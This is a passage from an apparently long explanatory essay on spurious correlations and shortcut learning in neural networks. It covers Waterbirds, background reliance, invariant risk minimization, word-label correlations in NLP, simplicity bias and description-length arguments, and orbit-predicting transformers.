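In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds that poses almost exactly this problem for real networks. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests, so that 95% of the waterbirds were on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. In the test pictures, each kind of bird appeared equally often on land and on water.

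After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 classified 97.3% of the test pictures correctly, with the four combinations of bird and background weighted by how common they were in training. On the combination with the lowest accuracy, it classified only 60.0% correctly. A network that used only the background would have scored zero on waterbirds on land and on landbirds on water, so this one had learned to use both bird and background.

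The researchers then replaced ordinary training, which reduces the average loss, with group distributionally robust optimization, which reduces the loss of whichever group currently has the highest. Accuracy on the hardest combination rose to 76.9%. It reached 84.6% when they also strongly penalised large parameter values, which stopped the network from memorising the rare pictures. With the same penalty, accuracy under ordinary training fell sharply to 21.3%, because a network that can't fit every picture lowers its average loss most by fitting the common ones.

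This method requires a background label for every training picture, so somebody must already suspect that background matters. The suspicion need not be exact. In a task of classifying celebrities' hair as blond or dark, the researchers suspected gender but replaced it with a related feature, wearing lipstick, and added four features they did not suspect, such as smiling. Accuracy on the hardest group was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they supplied gender itself and 37.8% with ordinary training under the same penalty.

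But protection against one change may not extend to another. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports tests on Waterbirds in which the mix of species changed within the rare combinations. Most earlier methods then lost a notable amount of accuracy on the hardest group, though they were supposed to handle the background feature.

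Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, studied backgrounds that nobody had arranged to match the labels. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect, fish and vehicle, with 5,045 training pictures in each. They also made versions of the pictures with the object removed or the background replaced. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified roughly 40 to 50% of test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, so backgrounds are informative in ordinary photographs too.

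To measure how much ordinary networks depend on the background, the researchers pasted each object onto a background from another picture. That picture came from the same class as the object in one set of images and from a randomly chosen class in the other. Both sets contain the marks of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them should come from how well the background matches the label. Networks trained on all of ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the random-class set than on the same-class set, and networks trained on the nine classes were 13 to 22 points less accurate.

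The loss was much larger when the researchers searched for the most misleading backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the network name the background's class. One insect background had this effect on about half of the non-insect objects. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on whether backgrounds are changed at random or chosen to mislead, and neither kind of picture is much like an ordinary photograph.

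Training on pictures with randomly matched backgrounds made a network 17.3 percentage points more accurate on such pictures. It also made the network less accurate on the original photographs, as we would expect from the calculation with grass. The background helps in those photographs, and ordinary networks needed it to classify about 35% of them correctly. Xiao and colleagues also found that more accurate networks tended to gain more from backgrounds but lose less accuracy when backgrounds changed. A network can evidently use the background and still recognise the object when the background is wrong.

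### Learning from several environments

If stability is what matters, a learner might be able to discover spurious features by comparing environments, but this requires a definition of what to look for. The definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* counts grass as spurious if, given shape (the core feature), grass is independent of the label in deployment but not in training.

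When the match rate is 95%, a picture that the shape detector labels "cow" shows a cow 99.4% of the time if it has grass and only 32% of the time if it doesn't, so grass adds information. When the match rate is 50%, the figure is 90% either way, so grass adds nothing. Grass therefore counts as spurious if the match rate in deployment is 50%.

At a match rate of 5%, 32% of the pictures with grass show cows, compared with 99.4% of those without. Grass is informative again, in the opposite direction, so it does not count as spurious under the definition. But a model that learned to follow grass does worst at this match rate. A better definition would depend on whether the link between grass and cows stays the same across environments.

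Arjovsky and colleagues do this. They point out that researchers usually shuffle all their examples together before training, which throws away the evidence of how links vary between sources. Their method, invariant risk minimization, keeps the environments separate. It looks for a representation Φ, a way of summarising each input, such that a single classifier w on top of it is the best one in every training environment. For the usual loss functions, this amounts to requiring that

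E[label | Φ(input) = h] is the same in every environment,

where E stands for the average and h is any value that the summary takes. Among the representations that satisfy this, the method prefers the one with the lowest total error.

In the cow and camel example, suppose that half the training pictures came from each of two countries, and that grass matched the label in 98% of pictures from one and 92% from the other. The overall rate is still 95%. The shape detector is right 90% of the time in both countries. When a picture shows grass, the probability of a cow is 98% in the first country and 92% in the second, but when the detector outputs "cow", the probability is 90% in both. Only the summary that keeps shape and drops grass passes the test.

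Grass is the better predictor in both of these countries, so a learner that counted only right and wrong answers would do best in each by following it. The countries differ in how probable each answer is, given the grass. Arjovsky and colleagues are betting that a link that varies a little between two known environments may vary a lot in a third.

They tested the method on handwritten digits, with one label for 0 to 4 and another for 5 to 9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even perfect digit recognition would predict the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each picture red or green. Colour matched the label in 80% of pictures in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. As with the cows, the unstable feature, here colour, predicted the label better in training.

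| Network | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The method nearly matched a network that received no colour information, even though nobody had specified that colour was the problem. It did require each picture to be labelled with the environment it came from.

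Later results for invariant risk minimization are much weaker. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) finds that with nonlinear models the method can fail badly unless the test data are sufficiently like the training data, which is when it is least needed. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) finds that the practical form of the method can miss invariances even in very simple problems, and can then generalise worse than ordinary training.

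Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, gave several methods a harder background test. They used an image generator to make about 152,000 realistic pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, such as beach, jungle and snow. In three of their six tests, each breed appeared against its usual background in 97% of pictures in one training environment and 87% in the other, and against a different background in the test pictures. In the other three, pairs of breeds appeared with pairs of backgrounds in training and exchanged them in the test pictures. Averaged over the six tests, a ResNet-18 scored 60.6% with invariant risk minimization and 63.1% with ordinary training.

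The best method reached 71.9%. Another, which makes the overall distribution of a network's internal features similar in all environments, reached 70.8%. Arjovsky and colleagues warned that matching distributions can enforce the wrong kind of invariance, because the mix of animals may differ between places. In these tests every breed was equally common everywhere, which may be why matching did no harm.

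These results weaken the hope that a learner with data from several environments will find out by itself which features to avoid. They don't refute the definition, because grass still has an unstable link to the label even if no existing algorithm can detect the instability.

### Why some links are stable

The link between causation and stability is clearest in an artificial example from Arjovsky and colleagues. Suppose A causes Y and Y causes B, with random noise at each step. A learner has to predict Y from A and B. In an environment where the variance of the noise in Y is 10, the best rule gives A a weight of 0.09 and B a weight of 0.91. Where that variance is 20, the weights are 0.05 and 0.95. If the rule uses only A, the best weight is 1 in both environments. If someone sets B to a million by hand, any rule that relies on B gives an absurd prediction, while the rule that uses only A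 is unaffected.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives a general reason to expect links without a direct causal explanation to be fragile. A complicated system usually consists of smaller, fairly independent parts, and a change of setting tends to alter only a few of them. The metal token predicted pneumonia because of two such parts: how each hospital placed its tokens and how many of its patients had pneumonia. A change in either would break the link. The effect of pneumonia on the lungs is a single part, and it stays the same from one hospital to another.

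This is only a tendency. In Bell and Wang's example, the moon's phase links the brightness of the night to the size of the tides, much as the hospital linked the token to the disease. The largest tides come at full moon and new moon, so very bright and very dark nights both go with large tides, and half-lit nights go with small ones. But this link depends on astronomy and gravity, which don't vary from port to port. Brightness is spurious under the causal definition, but it isn't under the stability definition unless the environments include cloudy nights or street lamps.

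The standard examples of spurious features also differ from one another when we ask what produces the link.

| Feature and label | What produces the link | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant skin and "elephant" | The animal's being an elephant gives it both its skin and its outline | A drawing, or a repainted picture |
| Grass and "cow" | Diet and farming put cows on grass, and photographers choose where to take pictures | A different place or photographer |
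| Shared words and "entails" | Related sentences tend to share words, and the people who wrote the dataset chose their wording | A different writer or sentence structure |

Texture is the hardest of these to call spurious on causal grounds, because if an elephant's skin is spurious for not being a cause, so is its outline. An elephant photographed on a beach instead of the savannah also still has wrinkled skin. Texture becomes unreliable if the environments include sketches, but in photographs of live animals its link to the label may be as stable as that of shape.

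Grass is only partly an effect of the animal's being a cow, because the choices of farmers and photographers come in between.

Whether any of these features counts as a cause also depends on what the label stands for, as Arjovsky and colleagues discuss in a dialogue between two students at the end of their paper. If the label records what the animal is, the animal causes the pixels and nothing in the picture causes the label, so a strict causal definition would make horns as spurious as grass. If the label records what an annotator wrote after looking at the picture, the pixels do cause the label, and a feature matters if changing it would change the annotator's answer.

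On the annotator reading, horns count as causes of the label and most backgrounds do not. For texture, though, this reading again relies on human-likeness. People shown a cat with elephant skin nearly always labeled it by shape, so shape would count as a cause of the label and texture mostly would not. That result depends on how the annotators see. The reading also doesn't apply to labels that come from elsewhere. In the students' example, an X-ray is labeled from the patient's biopsy, so nobody's interpretation of the image affects the label.

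### Words that predict labels

Language researchers have argued about these questions in more detail, partly because they can easily change one word and see what happens. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the most demanding position, that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in tasks that require understanding language. Even "amazing" should not predict that a film review is positive, because a competent reader knows the word can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and reads the rest before judging.

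On this view, a fair dataset would contain "amazing" equally often in positive and negative reviews, and they show how easily people upset that balance. If someone draws reviews from a balanced supply, but discards each negative review containing "amazing" with probability r and draws again, the share of reviews with "amazing" that are positive becomes 1/(2 − r). When r is 0.2, that share is 56%, which can't be distinguished from chance in 100 such reviews. In 10,000, the difference from 50% is more than ten times the expected random variation. Collecting more data in the same way therefore leaves the bias in place and makes it easier for a statistical test or a model to detect.

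According to Gardner and colleagues, the word "amazing" is helpful if the goal is to sort film reviews. It is a "red herring" only if the goal is to build a machine that understands how language expresses opinions. Their definition needs no knowledge of causes, but their reason for adopting it depends on the designer's purpose.

Eisenstein objects that the definition treats different cases the same way. Suppose that in a set of restaurant reviews, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label because these reviewers like pizza. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentence positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. It is also much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult.

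He uses a small artificial grammar to show that a feature can be correlated with a label without being causally relevant to it, and vice versa. A number α, between −1 and 1, controls how often praise goes with pizza and criticism with sushi. The share of pizza reviews that are positive is (1 + α)/2, so it is 80% when α is 0.6 and 20% when α is −0.6. "Pizza" predicts the label in both cases, although changing the word never changes the label. In a second example, half of the positive reviews use phrases like "was delicious" and half use phrases like "wasn't disappointing", while negative reviews are split evenly between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". No single word now predicts the label, but changing either the verb or the adjective reverses it.

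Eisenstein concludes that statistics alone cannot identify the correlations worth removing, since almost every word has some correlation with the label. Someone must supply knowledge of the task, for instance that actors' names should not affect whether a review is positive.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn the causal idea into two measures:

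- **probability of necessity:** how likely the label is to change if someone replaces the feature in an example that has both the feature and the label;
- **probability of sufficiency:** how likely the label is to appear if someone adds the feature to an example that has neither.

A film's title scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. Replacing "Titanic" with another title does not change whether a review is positive, so a model should ignore the title. The word "not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. A model must use "not" to determine whether two sentences contradict each other, but it will make mistakes if it predicts "contradiction" whenever the word appears. Joshi and colleagues call both kinds of feature spurious because neither is sufficient, but they want models to ignore only irrelevant features like the title.

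They place word overlap in the same group as "not". "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Changing one word of the second sentence, to "The teacher paid the doctor" or "The actor liked the doctor", removes the entailment, so overlap appears to be necessary for it. This complicates the idea that overlap predicts entailment only because of how annotators wrote their sentences.

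A weakness of this argument is that replacing "paid" with "liked" changes the sentence's meaning as well as its word overlap with the first sentence, and the change in meaning is enough to explain the new label. Joshi and colleagues themselves note that substituting a synonym doesn't change the label, even though it reduces overlap as much as any other new word. Overlap and entailment seem instead to both depend on meaning. That would make their link more like the one between an elephant's skin and its outline than the one between a token and a disease.

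Their experiments also show that the measured size of the problem depends on the test. On template-built pairs from McCoy and colleagues with complete overlap and no entailment, the model RoBERTa-large was right 56.2% of the time. On ordinary MNLI pairs with high overlap and no entailment, it was right 93.6% of the time. The template pairs often require knowledge of constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive, so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap.

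Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) show in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that if every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text, is balanced across labels, the data contain nothing to learn. In a training set where "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative, no single word predicts the label. But a model can still memorise that "very good" is positive, and it will then misread "not very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would prevent this, but the same problem would return with triples.

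They also doubt that perfect balance is desirable. People answer questions by relying on what is usually true, for example that someone who receives a present is happy or that a particular person is president. Each of these assumptions fails in some contexts, but a reader without them would understand very little.

### Who chooses the environments

Any definition based on stability has the same difficulty, because every link fails in some environment. Arjovsky and colleagues allow their full set of environments to include one in which someone has switched off the Sun, where a photograph would show neither cow nor grass. A critic can argue that choosing which environments count makes the definition depend again on what the designer wants.

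The choice of training environments can reverse which feature the test selects. In the earlier example, the two countries differed in how often cows stood on grass, and the invariant rule was to follow shape. Suppose instead that the two environments are clear and foggy days on the same farms. Grass matches the label 95% of the time in both, while the shape detector is right on 90% of clear pictures and 70% of foggy ones. Grass's link to the label is now stable, but the shape detector's is not, so the same test selects grass and rejects shape.

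Researchers often use existing divisions of their data as environments. *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) treats encyclopedias, news, social media and film subtitles as separate environments and describes these divisions as natural. They are convenient, but they reflect how people publish text, and a link might be stable across all of them and still fail in medical notes. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes tests in which an analyst changes a property believed to be irrelevant and checks whether the model's answer changes. The analyst's belief determines which property is tested, and that belief can be wrong.

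Arjovsky and colleagues use causes to limit which environments count. An environment may change anything except how the label depends, on average, on its direct causes, provided that the noise stays within bounds and causation never runs in a loop. The rules that are invariant across all such environments are exactly those that predict the label from its direct causes. This gives a principled range of environments, but only after someone has decided what the label stands for. The range is also far wider than most users need. A farmer counting cattle in a Swiss valley has no reason to give up a useful clue because it would fail on a camel farm.

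They also explain why some ways of dividing data are bad. Two random halves of one dataset have the same statistics, so comparing them doesn't show which links vary. Dividing by an arbitrary property can create variation with no wider meaning. If someone put all the pictures that the shape detector got right in one group and all its mistakes in another, the detector would look completely unstable, though nothing about cows or cameras had changed.

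The best reply to the critic is that choosing the range of environments does not settle which feature is better to follow. Suppose a designer wants a classifier for the farms of one country and believes that 5% of the pictures will come from places, such as barns, where grass does not help identify the animal. By the earlier calculation, grass would match the label in about 93% of all pictures, and following it would be better than following shape. If the true share is 12%, grass matches the label in just under 90% of pictures, and the designer is wrong to prefer it, even though the designer's intention is the same in both cases.

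Sometimes the task itself shows which changes should not affect a model's predictions. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* tests models that predict which of several search algorithms will do best on a given problem. Some of these algorithms use only the ranking of candidate solutions, not their scores. Stretching the scores without changing the ranking does not affect how these algorithms behave, so it should not change predictions of their performance either. When the researchers stretched the scores of their test problems this way, R² (a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect) fell from 0.85 to 0.23 for a model that used every available measurement. A model limited to measurements that stretching does not affect had an R² of 0.45 on both the original and stretched problems.

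The correct answers were the same before and after the stretching, so the researchers' preference for another rule can't alone explain why the model failed. But on the original problems, the model with the extra measurements did much better than the other, and someone who will only meet problems like those would do well to use it.

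## Simplicity, and simple for whom

A learner that sees only training pictures cannot check which links will hold elsewhere. If several rules fit the pictures, its inductive bias determines which one it learns. Researchers often describe this bias as a preference for simple rules, meaning only that training usually ends with a simpler rule rather than a more complex one. If shortcuts are simpler than intended rules, this would help explain why they are so common. It would also suggest another sense of "natural", in which a rule is more natural if a learner reaches it more easily. A shortcut could then be more natural than the intended rule. Whether shortcuts are simpler depends on what "simple" means, and researchers measure simplicity in several ways.

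### Counting cuts

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built artificial data in which they could measure exactly how simple each feature was. Their measure is the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the labels as well as the feature allows. Suppose a feature is a number between −1 and 1. If all positive examples lie above 0.1 and all negative ones below −0.1, one cut at zero separates them. If the labels alternate in five bands along the line, separating them takes four cuts, so the feature is more complex.

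Each example in one dataset consisted of 50 numbers, any of which was enough to predict the label perfectly. One number predicted it with a single threshold, while each of the other 49 required dividing its values into five bands. After training several kinds of network, the researchers shuffled some of the numbers among the examples to break their link to the label. Shuffling the single-threshold number reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 others had no effect. The networks could have learned the bands, because they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the single-threshold number before training.

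The researchers found the same pattern with pictures. They placed a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a 1 above a photograph of a truck, and trained four convolutional networks to tell the pairs apart. All four relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In another dataset, the simple number predicted the label only 95% of the time, while the others, now with seven bands each, predicted it perfectly. The networks still used the simple number, though it was the worse predictor, and scored about 95% on new examples. In the case of cows and camels, by contrast, a learner relied on grass because grass predicted the label better than shape did.

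Shah and colleagues suggest that simplicity bias explains shortcuts, hypothesizing that spurious features are simple. Their experiments don't test that hypothesis, since nobody had a reason to intend the network to use the truck rather than the digit. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that researchers use partly artificial data for such tests because they have no general definition of a feature.

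*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) complicates the result with digits and vehicles. It examines the leading components of what networks learn on this task and reports that they generally do respond to the vehicle. Both findings could be right, because a network can represent the vehicle internally without using it to produce the answer.

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) also provides evidence, from less artificial pictures, in tasks where texture determines the label. Networks tended to use a few low-frequency components (patterns that change slowly across the picture), although the many high-frequency components predicted the label better. So texture isn't always the easy option, and a network may use coarser patterns when its designer wants it to use fine texture.

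### Easy to extract and good at predicting

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that affect which features a network uses. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input.

Each generated example came from two hidden numbers, a core feature that indicated the correct label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that did so no more often. The input was the sum of these two numbers after each was multiplied by an amplification factor and spread over 100 input values in a random direction. Amplifying a feature makes its signal larger without changing how well it predicts the label.

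When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they could rely more on a feature even when it was less predictive. The statistically best classifier may also make some use of the shortcut, so the researchers counted as bias only a network's reliance beyond that classifier's. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the core feature, deeper networks were more biased than shallow ones.

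Nonlinearity mattered too. A linear network, whose output is just a weighted sum of its inputs, was relatively unbiased. Networks with a common nonlinear step called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, were not. For a simplified ReLU network, Hermann and colleagues derived which of two features has more influence. It is the one with the larger value of

a × μ,

where a is the amplification and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero, measured in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04. The worse predictor therefore has more influence once its amplification is about 1.24 times that of the better one. This tells us only the direction of the bias, and the derivation uses several approximations.

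In images, an object's size can have the same effect as amplification. The researchers drew a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. When the circle was much larger than the square, a ResNet-18 relied on the circle even if the square was the better predictor. Backgrounds are also usually large. On the Waterbirds images, a network used the background more than its predictive value justified. Enlarging the bird or removing the background's colour made the network better at recognising birds in unusual places.

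Availability depends on how the data represent grass or birds, and is not a property of the grass or birds themselves. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies the numbers by 1,000, which can make the length more available to a network even though the length and what it predicts are unchanged. Similarly, cropping a photograph around a cow can make the grass less available, because it leaves fewer pixels of grass.

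Availability and predictivity can be hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rose when the researchers strengthened its correlation with the correct label. Availability also affects when a network learns a feature. Li and colleagues, who model training as an evolutionary game, found that a network trained on coloured digits learned colour rapidly at first and that the digit became dominant only later. Using fewer examples for each update reduced the reliance on colour, so batch size can also affect which rule a network learns.

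### A built-in Occam's razor

Simplicity can also help a learner. Occam's razor is the traditional advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations. Mingard, Rees and colleagues argue in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) that networks follow something like it before they are trained on any data.

They studied networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so a rule is a list of 128 answers, one for each combination. There are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They measured a rule's complexity, K, by how much a method related to file compression could shorten its list. A list that alternates "no" and "yes" compresses well, but most lists hardly compress.

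They then set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which rule it computed each time. The probability of a rule fell roughly in proportion to 2⁻ᴷ. This is a very strong bias, but complex rules are also far more numerous, since the number of rules with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. For example:

- A particular rule with K = 20 is 2⁸⁰ times as likely as a particular rule with K = 100.
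- There are about 2⁸⁰ times as many rules with K = 100.
- The network is therefore about equally likely to compute a rule of either complexity.

If each rule's probability fell only as 2⁻ᴷᐟ², the network would be about a trillion times as likely to start with some rule of K = 100 as with some rule of K = 20, so it would almost always start with a complex rule.

To test whether the bias affects learning, the researchers weakened it by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. There are 2⁶⁴ rules that fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than guessing. Networks with the strong bias did much better than those with the weak bias when the correct rule was simple, but both did badly when it was complex.

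Every learner does equally well on average over all possible correct rules, a result known as a no-free-lunch theorem. The razor therefore helps only because the rules people want networks to learn tend to be simple by this measure. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the success of networks in science reflects something deep about the structure of the natural world.

This doesn't conflict with the evidence on shortcuts. In these tests one fixed rule supplied all 128 answers, so only the inputs differed between training and testing. A bias toward simplicity that helps a network under those conditions could still lead it to identify cows by the grass around them. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends the opposite of Occam's razor for difficult problems. If a very simple network seems to solve a problem that engineers have failed to solve for decades, it has probably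 found a superficial feature that works only in the training conditions.

### The language of a rule

Researchers have proposed other measures of simplicity. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) counts a network as simple if a low-degree polynomial fits how its output changes along a path from one example to another. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) proposes a measure based on frequencies.

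These measures can disagree. Suppose a rule labels the odd numbers from 0 to 127 "yes" and the even numbers "no". On a number line, the answer changes at every step, so the rule needs 127 cuts. If we write the numbers in binary, only the last digit matters, and one cut is enough. As a list of answers, the rule is "no, yes" repeated 64 times, which compresses well. The rule is the same in each case, but we have described it in different languages.

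The stars and moons provide a more important example, because there the choice of language goes with a choice of network. Let x be the distance of the figure to the right of the canvas's centre and y its distance above the centre. The product xy is positive in the two corners that held stars in the training pictures and negative in the two that held moons, so the position rule is very short:

answer "star" if xy > 0, and "moon" if xy < 0.

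In English, the position rule is "top right or bottom left", and the "or" makes it sound like two rules joined together. The shape rule is easier to state because English already has the word "star".

A network receives 40,000 pixel values, not English words or the figure's coordinates. Suppose white pixels have the value 1 and all others 0. We can give each pixel in the two star corners a weight of +1 and each pixel in the two moon corners a weight of −1, then add up the weighted values. The total is positive for every star in the training pictures and negative for every moon. The position rule is therefore a single weighted sum, which is as simple as a rule can be by Shah and colleagues' measure.

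Counting white pixels is also a weighted sum, with a weight of +1 on every pixel, but it separates the figures by a smaller margin. If a star had 900 white pixels and a moon 600, their counts would differ by 300, while their totals under the position rule would differ by 1,500. This may be why the fully connected network learned position, although size would also have worked.

| Language | Position rule | Shape rule |
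|---|---|---|
| English | "Top right or bottom left" | "A star" |
| Coordinates centred on the canvas | xy > 0 | A long formula for the outline |
| A separate weight for every pixel | One weighted sum | A separate pattern for each place a star could be |
| The same small filters everywhere, then an average | Not available | Filters that detect points or curves |

The last two rows correspond to the fully connected and convolutional networks. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network's design prevents it from using the position rule. In effect, the design gives the network a language that cannot express a figure's position.

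*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) makes the comparison with languages precise. It treats any measure of complexity as a description language, which gives each rule f a length ℓ(f) such that

Σ 2^(−ℓ(f)) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all rules. A rule that a learner cannot represent has infinite length. The condition means that short descriptions are scarce, since at most 2ᵏ rules can have a length of k or less. If a language gives some rules short descriptions, it must give others longer ones.

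Every learner prefers simple rules in some language. If a learner reaches rule f with probability P(f), we can define the length of f as −log₂ P(f), which makes the most likely rules the shortest. The claim that networks prefer simple rules is therefore informative only if we choose the language without looking at what the networks do. Mingard and colleagues meet this requirement because they took their compression measure from earlier work and then found that it predicted which rules came up most often.

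### What the invariance theorem guarantees

There is a well-known reason to think that the choice of language doesn't matter much. A universal language is one in which it is possible to write any computer program. Let K_A(f) be the length in bits of the shortest program for rule f in language A, and K_B(f) its length in language B. The invariance theorem says that for any two universal languages there is a constant c such that, for every rule f,

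|K_A(f) − K_B(f)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter written in A that can run programs written in B. This interpreter followed by a rule's shortest program in B is a description of the rule in A. The rule's shortest description in A is therefore longer than its shortest in B by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

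The constant c is the same for every rule, so it hardly matters for rules with extremely long descriptions. But the descriptions of a shortcut and an intended rule may differ in length by only a few bits. If c is 1,000 and the shortcut takes 100 bits in A while the intended rule takes 130, then under the theorem the shortcut could take 400 bits in B and the intended rule 150, which would reverse their order.

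We can always construct a language that does this. Let the single symbol 0 stand for the intended rule, and let every other program consist of a 1 followed by a program in A. The new language is still universal, but the intended rule now takes 1 bit and the shortcut takes 101. Someone who preferred the shortcut could reserve 0 for it instead. Both languages look rigged, but the theorem applies to them as it does to any other universal language.

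The constant can also be large without any rigging. Mingard and colleagues wrote each rule as a list of answers to 128 inputs in a fixed order. If we put the inputs in a random order instead, the rule for odd numbers becomes an irregular string that hardly compresses. Describing a random order of 128 items takes about 716 bits, since there are 128! such orders. But we can write out any rule with 128 bits, so the theorem can't show which rule is simpler when the constant is 716. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures of complexity, so their finding doesn't depend on this one measure, but the theorem doesn't explain why the measures agree.

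#### Whether more data helps

Data can often correct a bad choice of language. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) discusses learners that combine the predictions of many predictors, giving each a starting weight. Solomonoff induction is one such proposal, which covers computable predictors in general and favours short programs. The combined predictor's total loss in bits exceeds that of any member by at most −log₂ w, where w is the member's starting weight. If a member starts with a weight of 2⁻¹³⁰, the combined predictor therefore loses at most 130 bits more than that member, however long the sequence.

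But the guarantee concerns only the data that arrive. If a shortcut and an intended rule agree on every training example, the data never change the odds between them. If the shortcut starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the intended rule with 2⁻¹³⁰, the odds favour the shortcut by about a billion to one, and a million pictures of cows on grass would leave them unchanged, although a few pictures of cows on a beach could reverse them.

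Even a cleverer general-purpose learner needs some bias. Sterkenburg presents a simple version of an argument for this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable method of predicting the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, we can build a sequence by always choosing a digit to which the method gives a probability of at most one half. A computer can generate this sequence, but the method never learns to predict it.

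The amount of data matters more when the rules fit unequally well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as a learner that minimises

L(rule) + N × (extra bits per example),

where L is the length of the rule, N is the number of examples, and the extra bits measure how much worse the rule predicts the labels than the best possible rule does. Here is an invented example:

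| Rule | Length | Extra bits per example | When it has the lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 100 bits | 0.32 | Fewer than 1,000 examples |
| Animal only | 400 bits | 0.02 | 1,000 to 100,000 examples |
| Animal plus detailed clues to the location | 2,400 bits | 0 | More than 100,000 examples |

With more data, this learner first switches from the simple shortcut to the intended rule, then eventually to a complicated rule that may fail in new places. A preference for simplicity can therefore work for or against the intended rule. Marty and colleagues tested the model on digits with informative colours and with small watermarks that had to be memorised. They report that networks switched between features in the same order as an ideal compressor. They also note that L depends on the learning algorithm, which may already contain knowledge about the task.

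### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

In the examples so far, people clearly regard one rule as the shortcut, but planetary orbits have two respectable descriptions. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the Sun and the planet, proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them.

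In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were extremely accurate (R² above 0.9999).

They then trained the model further to predict the force on a planet. If it had organised the orbits in Newton's way, a few examples of forces should have been enough, but its predictions for our solar system were poor. The researchers also gave it forces from 10,000 simulated solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The formulas were nonsensical, and each of five samples of solar systems produced a different one. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)),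 where m₁ is one of the two masses, and three didn't include distance at all.

These formulas approximate the model's predictions, and the model need not compute anything like them. The task may also add to the difficulty, because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit and so is hard to infer from the positions. The researchers did recover Newton's law from a comparison model, but that model received the true masses. Still, missing masses would not explain why the formulas left out distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

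Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern with the board game Othello. They took models that could predict legal moves and trained them further to reproduce the board. The models often got squares wrong, but the incorrect boards frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. The models seemed to group positions by the moves they allow, which is sensible for predicting the next move but not for answering other questions about the board.

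#### How much of the past a network sees

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem with orbits to how the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started each bin with a random internal code. Neighbouring bins therefore began with codes no more alike than those of distant bins, and even after training the codes only roughly reflected where the bins were.

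Liu and colleagues made three changes:

- **Smoothness:** they gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions had similar inputs.
- **Stability:** they added small random errors to past positions during training, so that the network's own mistakes would not quickly build up.
- **Locality:** they varied how many past positions the network could use.

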